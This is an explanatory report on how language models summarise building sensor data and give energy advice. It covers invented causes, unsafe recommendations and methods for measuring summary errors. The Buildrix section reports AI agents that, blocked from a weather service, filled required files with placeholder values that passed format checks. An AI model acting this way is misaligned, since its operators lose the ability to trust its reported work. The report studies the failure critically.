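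The published example shows how a model can add causes that the statistics did not establish. At 14:00 on 15 April 2019, energy use in a Google office was 35% higher than in the preceding hours. Occupancy ranked first in the statistical test, with an F-statistic of 9.7, and zone temperature ranked second, with 7.4. Chilled water flow ranked third but had not changed, so the prompt included only the first two, each marked as rising. The model wrote that an influx of people had raised the temperature, which made the chiller run harder. Nothing in the prompt linked occupancy to temperature or mentioned the chiller. A chiller can work harder at the same flow if the water returns warmer, but the prompt did not include the return water temperature.

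A simpler explanation is that the day was a Monday and the comparison period, the preceding 24 hours, began on Sunday afternoon. Occupancy, temperature and energy use would all normally be higher on a Monday afternoon than on a Sunday night. Comparing the readings with those from earlier Mondays would show whether they were unusual.

In tests, the system's first-ranked cause matched the experts' label for 84.7% of 200 peaks in the Google offices and 80% of 60 in the Berkeley office. A language model without the statistics matched 61.3% and 57%. This is decent evidence that the statistics improve agreement with experts, but weaker evidence that the system identifies the true causes, because the experts also worked from records after the event and nobody changed anything in the buildings to check. The training examples came from the same buildings as the test, so the system's performance in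 other buildings is unknown.

Guha Neogi and colleagues also tested the two halves of the system separately. The statistics alone, which returned only the name of the top cause, were right 82% of the time, about as often as the full system. Facility managers rated these answers 2.1 out of 5 on average, and the full explanations 4.0 to 4.2. When the language model received three randomly chosen variables instead, it was right 65.3% of the time, perhaps because a few common causes account for many of the peaks. The managers rated those explanations 3.0, so they preferred fluent text based on random variables to a more accurate answer without an explanation.

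## How a summary becomes energy advice and how the advice goes wrong

Once a summary gives a cause, it is easy to recommend an action. If stopping the ventilation earlier seems to have reduced electricity use, the obvious advice is to stop it earlier still. That advice relies on a predicted saving that past readings alone cannot confirm, and following it may put people or equipment at risk.

### The parts of a recommendation

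A complete recommendation has five parts: a finding, an assumed cause, an action, a predicted saving and the limits the action must respect. Suppose a model gives the manager of the invented office this advice: "Electricity use fell by 17% after the ventilation began stopping an hour earlier. Stop it another hour earlier to save a further 70 kWh a day." The table breaks this advice down and adds two details to the example: the toilet extractor fans run on the same schedule as the ventilation, and some staff stay late.

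| Part | What the advice assumes | What is wrong | Better advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Electricity use fell by 17% | The fall comes from the meter outage, and use really rose by about 3% | Check the meter first |
| Assumed cause | The earlier stop reduced use | Warmer weather began at the same time | Test the new schedule before extending it |
| Action | Stop the ventilation another hour earlier | The same schedule runs the toilet extractor fans | Change only the office fans |
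| Predicted saving | 70 kWh a day | Fans that draw 5 kW use 5 kWh in an hour | Expect about 5 kWh, and decide whether that is worth the effort |
| Limits | None | Some staff work until the present stopping time | Keep the air supply on while people are in the office |

An error in the finding or the cause can remove the reason for acting, while an inflated saving may still come with a sensible action. The saving is the easiest part to check without more data. Saving 70 kWh in one hour would mean switching off 70 kW of equipment, but the whole office averages only about 17 kW over a day (406.6 kWh ÷ 24 hours). Converting the saving to money adds another chance of error, since the household agent that He and Jazizadeh tested scored only 49% on cost questions.

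### Right diagnosis, wrong action

Advice can be wrong even when every number in the summary is right and the model has found the true cause. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating language models' advice in process plants, gives the example of a chemical reactor that loses its cooling. A model may identify this fault and still propose a step that breaks a procedure, depends on a suspect flow reading, goes beyond what the model is allowed to do or comes too late. The framework therefore assesses the action separately from the diagnosis.

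To do this, it turns the advice into a structured record of the action and its settings, the diagnosis, the evidence, any checks already made, the model's authority and confidence, and how to reverse the action or recover from it. For a building, the last item separates a schedule change, which an operator can undo the next morning, from switching off the heating in a frost, which may burst a pipe.

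Misra and colleagues also count "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid actions, so a model that hasn't found the cause can still give good advice. In the office example, "check the meter before changing the schedule" is better advice than any new stopping time. The framework so far covers only two types of plant, a reactor and a distillation column, but the distinction between diagnosis and action applies as well to a boiler room.

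### Physical limits on saving energy

Most energy-saving actions reduce airflow, temperature or running time, and each has a minimum. Sensor logs usually don't include these minimums, so the model has to rely on its training text unless the developer supplies them. Rules differ by country and building type, so the figures below are examples.

Approved Document F, the government's ventilation guidance for England, sets a minimum outdoor air supply for offices of 10 litres per second for each person or 1 litre per second for each square metre of floor, whichever is higher. A 300 m² office with 20 people therefore needs 300 litres per second, although the per-person rate gives only 200. Following advice to reduce the air supply in line with attendance could take it below the floor-area minimum on days when few people come in.

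A large overnight temperature cut can cause damp walls in a room whose daytime readings look fine. Cooler air can hold less water vapour, so relative humidity rises as the temperature falls, even if nobody adds moisture. Air at 21 °C and 50% humidity reaches about 68% when it cools to 16 °C, and about 89% against a wall at 12 °C. Mould can grow on many surfaces above roughly 80%. The US Environmental Protection Agency recommends keeping relative humidity below 60%, and ideally between 30% and 50%. *A Prototypical Decision-Support Tool for Household Energy Management* (Baghaei Daemei, 2026) cites New Zealand guidance that a heating setpoint of 18 to 21 °C balances warmth, mould risk and electricity use.

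The American Red Cross advises people who leave home in cold weather to keep the heating at 55 °F (about 13 °C) or higher. This protects the pipes even when the house is empty, since a pipe inside an outer wall can be much colder than the thermostat in the hall. In larger buildings, the water coils that heat incoming air can also freeze. Following advice to switch off a circulation pump overnight would save a little electricity but might cause a coil to freeze and burst.

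*Legionella* bacteria, which cause a serious form of pneumonia, multiply in water between about 20 and 45 °C. The UK's Health and Safety Executive advises storing hot water at 60 °C or above and having it reach the taps at 50 °C or above within a minute (55 °C in healthcare buildings). Lowering a tank from 60 to 50 °C in a room at 20 °C would cut the heat lost through its walls by about a quarter. Advice to do so would be dangerous even if the summary stated the saving, tank temperatures and water use correctly.

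Advice to control temperature more tightly can cause short-cycling, in which a compressor starts and stops too often and wears out sooner. The manufacturer sets minimum running and resting times, and many home thermostats enforce a rest of about five minutes. Suppose a room warms by 0.1 °C a minute with the cooling off and cools at the same rate with it on. If the controller lets the temperature vary by 1 °C, the compressor runs for ten minutes and rests for ten. Advice to narrow that range to 0.3 °C would reduce both times to three minutes. Energy readings taken every 15 minutes would barely change, because the compressor would still run half the time.

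### A drifting carbon dioxide sensor

Consider an invented office of 150 m² where 20 people each receive 10 litres of outdoor air per second, exactly the English minimum. A seated adult breathes out about 0.005 litres of carbon dioxide per second. Once the concentration has settled, it follows from a simple balance:

indoor concentration = outdoor concentration + carbon dioxide exhaled per person ÷ outdoor air per person

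The outdoor air contains 430 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide, and the office level is 500 ppm higher, at 930 ppm. But the office sensor has drifted and reads 300 ppm too low, so the log shows 630 ppm. The summary reports this logged figure correctly. Because 630 ppm is far below the building's target of 1,000 ppm, the summary says the office has more fresh air than it needs and recommends halving the supply. Based on the faulty reading, this would double the 200 ppm above the outdoor level to 400 ppm, giving a reading of 830 ppm.

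| | Before the change | Predicted after it | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor air per person | 10 litres a second | 5 litres a second | 5 litres a second |
| Sensor reading | 630 ppm | 830 ppm | 1,130 ppm |
| True concentration | 930 ppm | 830 ppm | 1,430 ppm |

Halving the supply would save roughly 19 kWh of heat in a ten-hour day, because warming 100 litres of air per second from 5 to 21 °C takes about 1.9 kW. An operator who judged the advice by the heating meter would call it a success, even though the staff would be getting half the minimum fresh air.

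The drift is visible elsewhere in the log. After a night with nobody in the office, the concentration should be close to the outdoor level, but this sensor reads 130 ppm, which is impossible in ordinary air. After the change, a reading 300 ppm above the prediction is another sign of a problem, although a summary might attribute it to a busy day.

The overnight check does not catch every faulty sensor. Some CO2 sensors recalibrate themselves by treating their lowest recent reading as outdoor air. In a control room staffed around the clock, the true minimum might be 700 ppm, but the sensor would gradually shift to reporting it as about 430 ppm. Its lowest readings would then look normal, so only a second instrument would reveal the error. Without one, the model could still compare the measured airflow with the legal minimum before recommending less ventilation.

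### From charts to recommendations

A system from the University of Sharjah shows how a correlation can become advice. In *Extracting Actionable Insights from Building Energy Data using Vision LLMs*, Bechar, Oulefki and colleagues (2025) recorded the electricity use of seven appliances in a university building for 16 months. They converted the readings into three-dimensional charts, some of which show how strongly the data vary at different timescales. They then trained vision language models to describe the patterns in the charts and recommend ways to save energy.

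In the published example, the model received a chart of a water dispenser's energy use against humidity over 300 days. It divided the data into three groups:

| Humidity | Energy use | The model's label |
|---|---|---|
| 30–50% | 0.8–1.2 kWh | High efficiency |
| 50–70% | 0.6–1.0 kWh | Standard usage |
| 70–90% | 0.4–1.4 kWh | Inefficient usage |

The model recommended scheduling the dispenser for periods of low humidity and connecting it to the HVAC system to optimise humidity. But in the model's own figures, the "high efficiency" group used more energy than the standard one. The figures can't show efficiency in any case, because they don't include how much water the dispenser cooled or heated. Humidity may simply vary with the season and the number of people in the building. Controlling a building's humidity for the sake of an appliance that uses about 1 kWh could easily use more energy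 than it saves.

Bechar and colleagues scored the generated text with measures that include ROUGE-L and BLEU, which compare its wording with a reference text. The best model scored 0.782 and 0.671 out of 1 on the dispenser and humidity data. These scores are high, but they don't measure whether following the advice would save energy. The training set had only 27 examples for each type of weather data.

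### Different advice for the same building

In *Exploring automated energy optimization with unstructured building data*, Xiao and Xu (2024) tested whether the same data produces the same advice each time, using a system that reads a building's energy audit report and recommends improvements. The system uses several language model agents. A planner chooses areas to investigate, researchers look up the building's details and engineering guidance, and an adviser writes the recommendations.

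For the main test, the researchers removed the human auditor's recommendations from a report and ran the system three times with the models at their least random setting. Each run produced 15 to 30 recommendations, but the three runs covered 82%, 55% and 64% of the auditor's measures. Those percentages match 9, 6 and 7 out of 11 measures, so an operator who saw only the second run would have missed almost half of them.

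The omissions included installing solar panels and replacing the main heating and cooling equipment. Xiao and Xu point out that the system often suggested something with a similar aim, such as adding variable-speed drives to the existing equipment. Some variation is acceptable for their purpose, which was to give engineers a range of options. Coverage was much better for three other buildings, averaging 94% to 100%. But the system could not rank its suggestions by cost, so engineers would still have to do much of the work. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may vary less.

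Coverage also does not measure the quality of generated recommendations that are missing from the audit. If a run lists 30 measures and nine match the audit, the score is the same whether the other 21 are useful, pointless or unsafe. One invited expert reviewed the recommendations and considered them reasonable. No one appears to have published a study in which engineers rated the safety of generated energy advice. The facility managers in the InsightBuild study rated explanations rather than advice.

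Small changes to a prompt can also alter the advice. EDRC's *Quantifying prevalence of use and biases in energy-related advice*, the page of a British research project, gives one example in which ChatGPT changed its advice about heating appliances after a trivial change to the prompt. The project's planned experiments cover household bills, tariffs and shifting electricity use to other times.

Running a system several times can reveal unstable advice, but agreement between runs, or between models, doesn't make the advice correct. Shu and Zhao (2025), in *Can AI Make Energy Retrofit Decisions?*, asked seven models to choose improvements for 400 simulated American homes. When the aim was the shortest payback time, ChatGPT o1 and Grok 3 succeeded and failed on exactly the same homes. Their choices were among the five best options for only 19.5% of the homes.

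### A preference for existing plans

Advice may also depend on whether the model treats a plan as already in place. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes a study of 11 language models and more than 7,500 questions on subjects including home heating, vehicles, recipes and climate policy. The researchers put each question to at least six models, nearly 55,000 prompts in all.

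The effect was clearest in policy questions. When asked whether to proceed with a plan, the models agreed 70% of the time if it was already in place and 34% of the time if it was new. A gap this large suggests that the models may endorse a plan partly because it is already in place. Some preference for an existing plan can be reasonable, since changing course takes money and effort and people already know something about how the plan works.

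The 70% and 34% figures come from questions unrelated to running buildings, so the size of the effect in that setting is unknown. If the effect carries over, a model might approve a wasteful overnight heating schedule just because it is labeled as current in the prompt. A developer could test this by describing the same schedule as current in one prompt and as proposed in another. Seth Wynes, a professor at the University of Waterloo, suggests asking a chatbot to make the case for doing something new. For a building, that request should include the safety limits, because the model's preference for existing settings may also help preserve a minimum airflow that someone chose for good reason.

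### How to estimate a saving

A measure's payback time is its cost divided by what it saves each year. A $1,000 measure that saves $50 a year takes 20 years to pay for itself, while a $4,000 measure that saves $400 a year takes 10. In the study by Shu and Zhao, most models left out the annual savings and treated the cheapest measure as the one with the shortest payback time.

The models' choices matched the simulation's best option 38.8% of the time when the aim was to reduce carbon dioxide emissions, and 11.1% of the time when it was to minimise payback time. There were ten groups of options, so a random pick would be the best one 10% of the time and in the top five 50% of the time. On payback, the models' choices were in the top five only 32.6% of the time, which is worse than chance and suggests a consistent mistake. The focus on purchase price would explain it.

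Asking the models to consider both investment and energy savings made their reasoning more complete but often did not change the final choice. All seven models were released between September 2024 and February 2025, so current ones may do better. Specialised training may also help. *Catalyzing Informed Residential Energy Retrofit Decisions via Domain-Specific LLM* (2026) reports that a model built for this task consistently finds good options within a short list and gives the expected energy reduction, cost and payback for each. However, Neubauer and colleagues found that studies of such advice rarely compare it with actual energy outcomes.

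A single predicted figure also hides how uncertain the saving is. The New Zealand household tool that Baghaei Daemei describes, which uses fixed formulas instead of a language model, gives a range. By default, it assumes that a household could save 8% to 22% of its annual bill before adjustments for the home, which is NZ$240 to NZ$660 a year on a bill of NZ$250 a month. A range is less misleading than one number, but these percentages are assumptions that still need checking against measured energy use.

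Once a building has tried a change, an engineer can estimate the saving from measurements:

saving = expected use without the change − measured use with it

A baseline, such as the weather formula for the invented office, gives the expected use on the days of the trial. Suppose the alternating trial of stopping times, with 20 working days at each time, shows a weather-adjusted saving of 5 kWh a day. With the first week's standard deviation of 6.7 kWh, the standard error of the saving is 6.7 × √(2/20), or about 2.1 kWh, and the 95% range is roughly 0.7 to 9.3 kWh a day.

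Over 250 working days, the saving comes to between 175 and 2,325 kWh, or about $25 to $350 a year at an assumed price of $0.15 per kWh. This range covers only day-to-day variation. Errors in the baseline would widen it, and a trial in mild weather may not represent the whole year.

Adding up the savings from several recommendations can also overstate the total. Suppose an office has 10 kW of lighting that runs for ten hours a day. Lamps that use half the power would save 50 kWh a day, and switching the old lights off an hour earlier would save 10 kWh. Doing both would save 55 kWh, not 60, because switching the new lamps off an hour earlier saves only 5 kWh. A list of 30 recommendations may contain many such overlaps.

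The range can also change the decision. If the new ventilation schedule requires a technician's visit, which Srivastava says usually costs $750 to $1,500, even the highest estimated saving would take more than two years to cover that cost. If the manager can change the schedule from a screen, a saving near the bottom of the range may still be worthwhile, provided the office still gets enough fresh air.

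## How errors in summaries are measured

An operator needs to know roughly how often summaries are wrong before acting on recommendations based on them. Researchers measure this in several ways. The easiest are to compare a summary's wording with a reference text or rate how well it reads, but a summary that would mislead an operator can score highly on both.

### Scores for wording and fluency

Many automatic scores compare a generated text with a human-written reference. BLEU counts the short runs of words that the two share. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference for the invented office is "Electricity use rose by 3% in the second week," a summary with "fell" instead of "rose" is false but shares eight of the nine words, so its ROUGE-L score is 0.89. A correct paraphrase, "The office consumed slightly more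 power than the week before," shares only "the" and "week" in order and scores 0.21, about a quarter as much.

Descriptions of data normally share few words with the reference descriptions they are compared with. In *BEDTime* (2025), a benchmark for describing time series, the texts from three of the best models shared only about 7% of their tokens with the references. Sivalingam and colleagues add that overlap scores cannot show whether a number matches the data. Zhou and colleagues tried to solve this problem with their numeric fidelity score.

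Ratings for clarity have the same weakness, since "demand peaked at 221 kW" reads just as well as "demand peaked at 212 kW". Two other scores, SummaC and AlignScore, use trained models to estimate whether a source text supports the statements in a summary. They can detect contradictions but not omissions, because an omission leaves no statement to test.

### Events derived by rule

In event-based evaluation, software applies fixed rules to the data to list the events that a summary should mention, and a scoring program counts how many of them appear. Shukla, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring*, with sensor data from the homes of people with dementia. The public dataset covers 56 people and 2,803 days of monitoring, and includes heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, movement between rooms and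 sleep. They kept 100 of those days for the test.

The rules use standard medical ranges, such as 50 to 90 beats a minute for heart rate and 90 to 140 mmHg for systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two usual figures). A value outside its range is an abnormal event. If values stay outside the range for at least 30 minutes, that is a sustained event. Each day's summary then gets two scores:

recall = events that the summary mentions ÷ all events in that day's data

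coverage = types of measurement that the summary mentions ÷ all types recorded that day

A summary that mentions one of three abnormal events has a recall of 0.33. If it refers to four of five types of measurement, its coverage is 0.8, even if everything it says about them is wrong.

Shukla and colleagues gave the models raw readings as text, computed statistics, or charts. GPT-4o-mini rated the clarity of each summary from 1 to 5.

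| Input and model | Abnormal events found | Sustained events found | Coverage | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw readings, Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 46% | 3.27 |
| Raw readings, Llama 3 8B | 0% | 0% | 41% | 4.00 |
| Raw readings, Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 0% | 32% | 1.70 |
| Raw readings, Gemma 3 27B | 2.1% | 0% | 16% | 1.44 |
| Statistics, Llama 3.2 3B | 18.8% | 0% | 99% | 3.38 |
| Statistics, Llama 3 8B | 33.3% | 40% | 94% | 4.00 |
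| Statistics, Gemma 3 12B | 27.1% | 20% | 57% | 1.87 |
| Statistics, Gemma 3 27B | 36.7% | 60% | 16% | 1.79 |
| Charts, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.7% | 100% | 100% | 2.71 |

Neither clarity scores nor AlignScore reliably indicated how many abnormal events the summaries found. Llama 3 8B scored 4.00 for clarity both when it found no events and when it found a third of them. AlignScore was lowest for the chart summaries, which found the most events, and highest for Gemma 3 27B's summaries of raw readings, which found almost none.

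Statistics helped every text model, but the best of them still left out nearly two thirds of the abnormal events, a poor result given that the statistics included indicators of which values were abnormal. Coverage is a poor guide to such omissions. With statistics, Llama 3.2 3B mentioned nearly every type of measurement but found less than a fifth of the abnormal events, while Gemma 3 27B mentioned far fewer types but found twice as many events.

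The comparison between charts and text is weak evidence because only Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model than the others, received charts, and it received nothing else. The scoring program counts an event only if the summary names the vital sign and calls it abnormal, so "systolic pressure peaked at 177" would be a miss. The prompt for raw readings gave no normal ranges. The prompt for statistics listed them and included an instruction to write "Abnormally High" or "Abnormally Low", and the chart prompt went further, with whole sentences to fill in. Some of the zero scores may therefore reflect wording, but not all of them do. On one day with a systolic pressure of 177 mmHg, the model wrote that blood pressure had stayed within normal limits.

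The number of events also seems to have been small. All the scores for sustained events are multiples of 20%, as would be expected with five events. Most of the other scores fit a total of about 48 abnormal events, which would make Gemini's lead over the best text model about four events.

Recall counts an event as found even when the summary gets the details wrong. In another published case, systolic pressure peaked at 188 mmHg at 14:36 and was still high at 17:55, but the summary gave a peak of 150 mmHg between 13:00 and 13:30. The event still counts as found because the summary called the pressure abnormally high. A model could also raise its recall by calling more readings abnormal. The method flags mentions of events that did not happen, but the main results do not include a rate for them.

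The same approach would suit a building. An engineer could write rules to flag a room above 26 °C for 30 minutes during working hours, a fan running at midnight, or a main meter reading zero on a working day. However, the rules would apply only to logged data, so they would not flag a stuffy office if its carbon dioxide sensor read 300 ppm too low. A summary that ignored the problem would still get full marks.

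### Checking each claim

Claim-by-claim checking tests whether each statement in a summary is accurate. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (2020) describes an early version, in which people marked every error in 21 computer-written basketball reports. They found 418 errors, or about 20 per report, including 184 wrong numbers, 105 wrong names and 80 wrong words.

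To check a building summary, a checker splits the text into separate claims and decides what would make each one true. Code can recompute an average or a maximum from the log and test whether the stated value is within a set tolerance. Checking a claim about a trend requires a statistical test, and checking a claim about a cause requires a reading that would distinguish that cause from other possible ones.

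A summary of the office's second week reads, "Use averaged 336 kWh a day, down 17%. Thursday was highest at 425 kWh. The new schedule caused the fall."

| Claim | Against the raw log | Against what happened in the building |
|---|---|---|
| Use averaged 336 kWh | Passes: 1,681 ÷ 5 = 336.2 | False: the four days with a working meter averaged 420.25 kWh |
| Down 17% | Passes: 336.2 is 17% below 406.6 | False: use rose by about 3% |
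| Thursday was highest at 425 | Passes | True of the four days with a working meter |
| The new schedule caused the fall | Fails: the log does not separate the schedule from other causes | False: there was no fall |

Three of the four claims match the raw log, but only one is true of the building. Even that one needs a qualification, because nobody knows how much electricity the office used on Wednesday. A checker who first marks Wednesday as missing would catch the three that are untrue.

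The check would still give no mark for the meter outage, the most important fact of the week, because the summary has no sentence about it. Comparing the summary with a list of the week's events would reveal the omission. The list for week 2 might contain the outage, the earlier ventilation stop and the warmer weather, and the summary mentions only one of these.

The share of correct claims can also make whole summaries seem more reliable than they are. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, point out that if each of ten items independently has a 90% chance of being right, all ten will be right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). They add that errors in model output tend to cluster, so the formula is only a rough guide. In the office summary, for example, one unhandled zero makes both the average and the percentage wrong. An evaluation should therefore report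 how many summaries were free of errors as well as how many claims were right.

People are slow at marking errors in summaries and often disagree. For *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) paid screened crowdworkers to mark errors in generated weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. Each text took about two minutes, and 1,000 texts cost about $500. When the researchers reviewed 108 of the annotations, they judged only 45% fully correct. An engineer who knows the building should do better but would cost more.

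### Language models as judges

A model can do the same job for far less money. OpenAI's o3-mini annotated 1,000 of those texts for about $3.60. Kasner and colleagues judged 49.5% of the models' annotations correct across six models and two tasks, one of which was finding propaganda in news articles. That is close to the crowdworkers' rate. The models sometimes flagged harmless rounding as misleading and, more seriously, sometimes misread the data, for example by claiming that a forecast had no wind measurements when it did.

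In *Making Sense of Sensors*, an MIT Media Lab study of household water tanks, Rico and Larson (2026) generated a year of synthetic water-use data. They gave models prompts with computed statistics, sensor details and background on how households use water. Three language models then scored the answers against a rubric, a fixed list of criteria. The extra information raised the scores and reduced hallucinations, contradictions of the data and misuse of the background.

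*AxolRAG* (Rico), the project's web page, describes a comparison of an ordinary model, a fine-tuned model and a fine-tuned model that also retrieves background information. The judging criteria include whether an answer is based on the data, recognises patterns and expresses suitable confidence. The model with retrieval reached a "task success rate" of 96.6% on synthetic data and 91.1% on real sensor data. The page does not define success or give the other models' rates, so the size of the improvement is unclear. A language model used as a judge can also give a high score to an answer that contains a wrong number.

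To test how well language models judge explanations of time series, Sivalingam and colleagues showed six models a time series, a question and an explanation that was correct, partly correct with altered numbers, or incorrect. The models chose the right label 29% to 72% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When shown all three explanations together, the models picked the correct one 41% to 84% of the time. When they wrote explanations themselves, only 13% to 38% were fully correct.

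This supports the researchers' conclusion that checking an explanation is easier than writing one. They also call such judges reliable, which overstates the results. One of the six judges did worse than guessing, another did barely better than guessing, and the best mislabelled more than a quarter of the explanations. These were small or older models, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current leading model would do.

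A stronger judge, GPT-5.1, did well at ranking systems. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) compared GPT-5.1's error counts with those of three human annotators on texts from four systems. The correlation was 0.94 for weather forecasts, the closest of the paper's five subjects to sensor summaries. Forecasts were also the hardest subject for most of the systems. GPT-4.1's forecasts had 0.76 errors per text by GPT-5.1's count, compared with 0.12 for its short descriptions of people, places and things.

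A model can rank systems well without giving a usable error rate. On the same 48 forecasts, GPT-5.1 marked 167 incorrect facts and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked 218. They differed far more on misleading statements, marking 7 and 57, and the human annotators barely agreed with one another on that category either. The category matters for buildings because it arguably includes statements like "down 17%", which can match the log but imply something false.

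Judges may also accept wrong answers more often than they reject correct ones. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges on mathematics and general reasoning. For the three best judges, 60% to 65% of errors were wrong answers accepted as correct. Judges with a similar tendency would make summaries of building data look more accurate than they are.

Using three judges instead of one may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of three language models never beat the most accurate single judge, although that judge had the advantage of being picked with hindsight. The models also shared mistakes. When a separate scoring model was confidently wrong, the median of the three gave the same wrong answer in 73 of 84 cases. The tasks did not involve sensor data, but these results are a reason to treat agreement among the three MIT judges as weaker evidence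 than agreement among three independent checks.

### Scoring unsupported causes

Jung measured overclaims, including unsupported causes, using fixed questions that the data could not answer. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same failure in free text. Three models generated 14,922 explanations of unusual days in students' activity, sleep and mood records.

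Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each explanation with 16 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it names a cause the data do not support, treats two things that occurred together as cause and effect, or puts events in the wrong order. The score is the share of questions answered "yes", so 0 is best.

In the dataset with the worst scores, explanations averaged 0.168, or about 2.7 of the 16 faults. The average fell to 0.098, or about 1.6 faults, when the prompt told the models to stay within the evidence and admit gaps. Unsupported causes were the most common fault, and there were almost no errors in the order of events. Giving the models more sensor data did not reliably help. Sometimes it only led them to write a more detailed story, and a building with many points could have the same effect.

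The human check on this rubric is limited. Two of the researchers independently scored 100 explanations and agreed on 86% of the individual answers. If each answered "yes" about 15% of the time, they would have agreed on about 75% by chance. They agreed on whether an explanation had any fault in only three quarters of cases. The check tested whether people could apply the rubric consistently, not how often Claude applied it correctly.

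### Buildrix

Measured data can show whether some engineering work is correct, without anyone having to judge the text. *Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies this to whole building engineering projects that a person has already completed. Its pilot has eight tasks, five of which concern operation and control, including calibrating a building's thermal model and shifting its load to other hours. The other three are modelling a heat pump's cooling, forecasting the next day's occupancy and collecting weather data.

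An AI program writes a scoring script for each task from a rubric agreed in advance. Before the script scores the AI agents' files from 0 to 100, it must reproduce the engineer's reported results and pass them. A run succeeds if it delivers every required file and meets every threshold.

Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, each at three reasoning levels, made 414 runs. With clear instructions, the agents scored 78 on average and the engineers 84. The agents succeeded in 79% of runs. The engineers succeeded on every task, because a task enters the benchmark only if the engineer's result passes. An average run took nine minutes and cost $0.58, while engineers reported spending 8 to 160 hours per task.

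The instructions mattered more than the choice of model. On seven tasks, agents scored an average of 27 with the contributor's original request and 75 with a structured one. The share of successful runs rose from 5% to 76%. With the original requests, many failed runs produced reasonable work in an unusable form, such as one combined file instead of seven daily ones. Writing the structured request took contributors a median of 65 minutes. For a weekly summary, a structured request would specify the meter, the period and how to treat missing days.

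Advice from the engineers lowered the average score from 77 to 74. On the heat pump task, 15 of 18 runs with advice followed the engineer's method and matched the engineer's score of 94.4. Eleven runs examined the remaining errors at each outdoor temperature, found an operating mode the engineer had missed, and scored at least 99.5.

When the sandbox blocked access to a weather service, nine runs filled the required files with placeholder values. These failures were hard to see because the files passed the format checks and received half marks. Placeholder values in a building summary could also go unnoticed if a program checked only that every section was present and every number had a unit.

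Buildrix is good evidence that agents can do a substantial part of this work, although it has only eight tasks. It is much weaker evidence about written summaries, because its scripts score models, forecasts and data files. An agent could calculate last week's energy use correctly, pass the script's check and then describe a rise as a fall in its written summary.

### Repeated runs

Running the same request several times shows whether the answer is stable. Freeman and colleagues, engineers at the HVAC manufacturer Trane, had reason to test this because their system for questions about building data interpreted abbreviations such as MAT (mixed air temperature) differently from one session to the next. As a result, some of its diagnoses referred to the wrong component.

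Researchers tested five ways of improving prompts, running each one 100 times on a fixed task. GPT-5 compared every result with an answer to the plain prompt. It chose the version with structured equipment data in all 100 runs and the version with a glossary in 77. GPT-5 had also written the answers, which the researchers acknowledge is a weakness.

A repeatability test for building summaries should compare the figures, the direction of each trend and the named causes, since harmless changes of wording are common. Rare errors take many runs to find. An error that occurs in 5% of runs has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 20 runs, and it takes 59 runs to raise that chance to 95%.

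If code counts the outage as zero, generating the summary again would not reveal the error, because each summary would show a 17% fall.

### Planted faults and uneventful weeks

An engineer can test whether summaries report faults correctly by adding known faults to copies of real data. One copy might have a day of zero readings, another a room temperature sensor that drifts upwards by 1 °C, and another a fan that runs all night. The model summarises each copy, and the engineer counts how many summaries report the fault with the right equipment, time and size.

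When a fault is planted in the data, related readings have to change with it. If a fan is made to run all night, the main electricity meter should show higher use and the airflow readings should change too. Otherwise, the data contain a contradiction that a real fault would not produce. Small trials also leave a wide margin of error. If the model finds 15 of 20 planted faults, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 53% to 89%. These trials also test only the faults that someone thought to plant.

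A model could do well on this test by reporting a fault in every week. Testing it on the original, unaltered weeks as well would reveal this, provided engineers have judged those weeks uneventful. False alarms are a real risk, because the models tested by Ishikawa and colleagues readily found rules in random numbers. A model that raises no false alarms in 20 uneventful weeks could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 14%.

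### What each method catches and misses

A developer needs to combine methods, because an empty summary would pass both the test on uneventful weeks and a claim-by-claim check. None of the methods in the table shows whether advice is safe, since that also requires comparing each proposed action with the building's limits.

| Method | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap and clarity ratings | Unreadable or off-topic text | Wrong figures, false trends, omissions and unsupported causes |
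| Events derived by rule | Omission of any event on the list | Wrong details of a mentioned event, and anything outside the rules |
| Claims against the raw log | Misstated values, trends absent from the log, and causes that the log cannot support | Omissions, and false trends that come from bad readings |
| Claims against corrected data | The same, plus false trends from known data faults | Omissions, and sensor faults that nobody has found |
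| Language model as judge | Many false statements, and unsupported causes if the rubric asks about them | Some wrong numbers, and mistakes that the judges share |
| Scoring scripts, as in Buildrix | Wrong results in data files, models and forecasts | Errors in the accompanying text |
| Repeated runs | Figures, trends and causes that change between runs | Errors that recur every time |
| Planted faults | Omission or wrong description of a known fault | Kinds of fault that nobody planted |
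| Uneventful weeks | False trends and needless alarms | Omissions |

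## What happens when building operators act on the output

An operator may receive a summary in a weekly email, in a panel beside the floor plan or as a reply in a chat window, while a householder is more likely to see one in an energy app. The summary takes a minute to read, but the sensor readings behind it may be several clicks away. The harm an error does depends partly on whether the reader checks those readings before acting.

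Suppose an operator gets weekly summaries of 30 buildings, each containing ten claims. Checking all 300 at two minutes each would take ten hours a week, so the operator will probably check only the surprising ones. In the invented office, a 17% fall in electricity use just after someone shortened the ventilation hours isn't surprising, because it looks like the result the manager was hoping for. The manager would see the zero on Wednesday by glancing at the chart of daily use, but has no reason to open the chart after reading the summary.

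In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a dashboard or a chatbot built on a language model and asked them to complete three manufacturing tasks of increasing difficulty. Chatbot users reported less effort and finished the easier tasks faster, but both advantages shrank as the tasks got harder. Neither tool led to consistently more accurate decisions. Participants did not prefer the chatbot as the only basis for later decisions, which suggests many would still want to see a chart.

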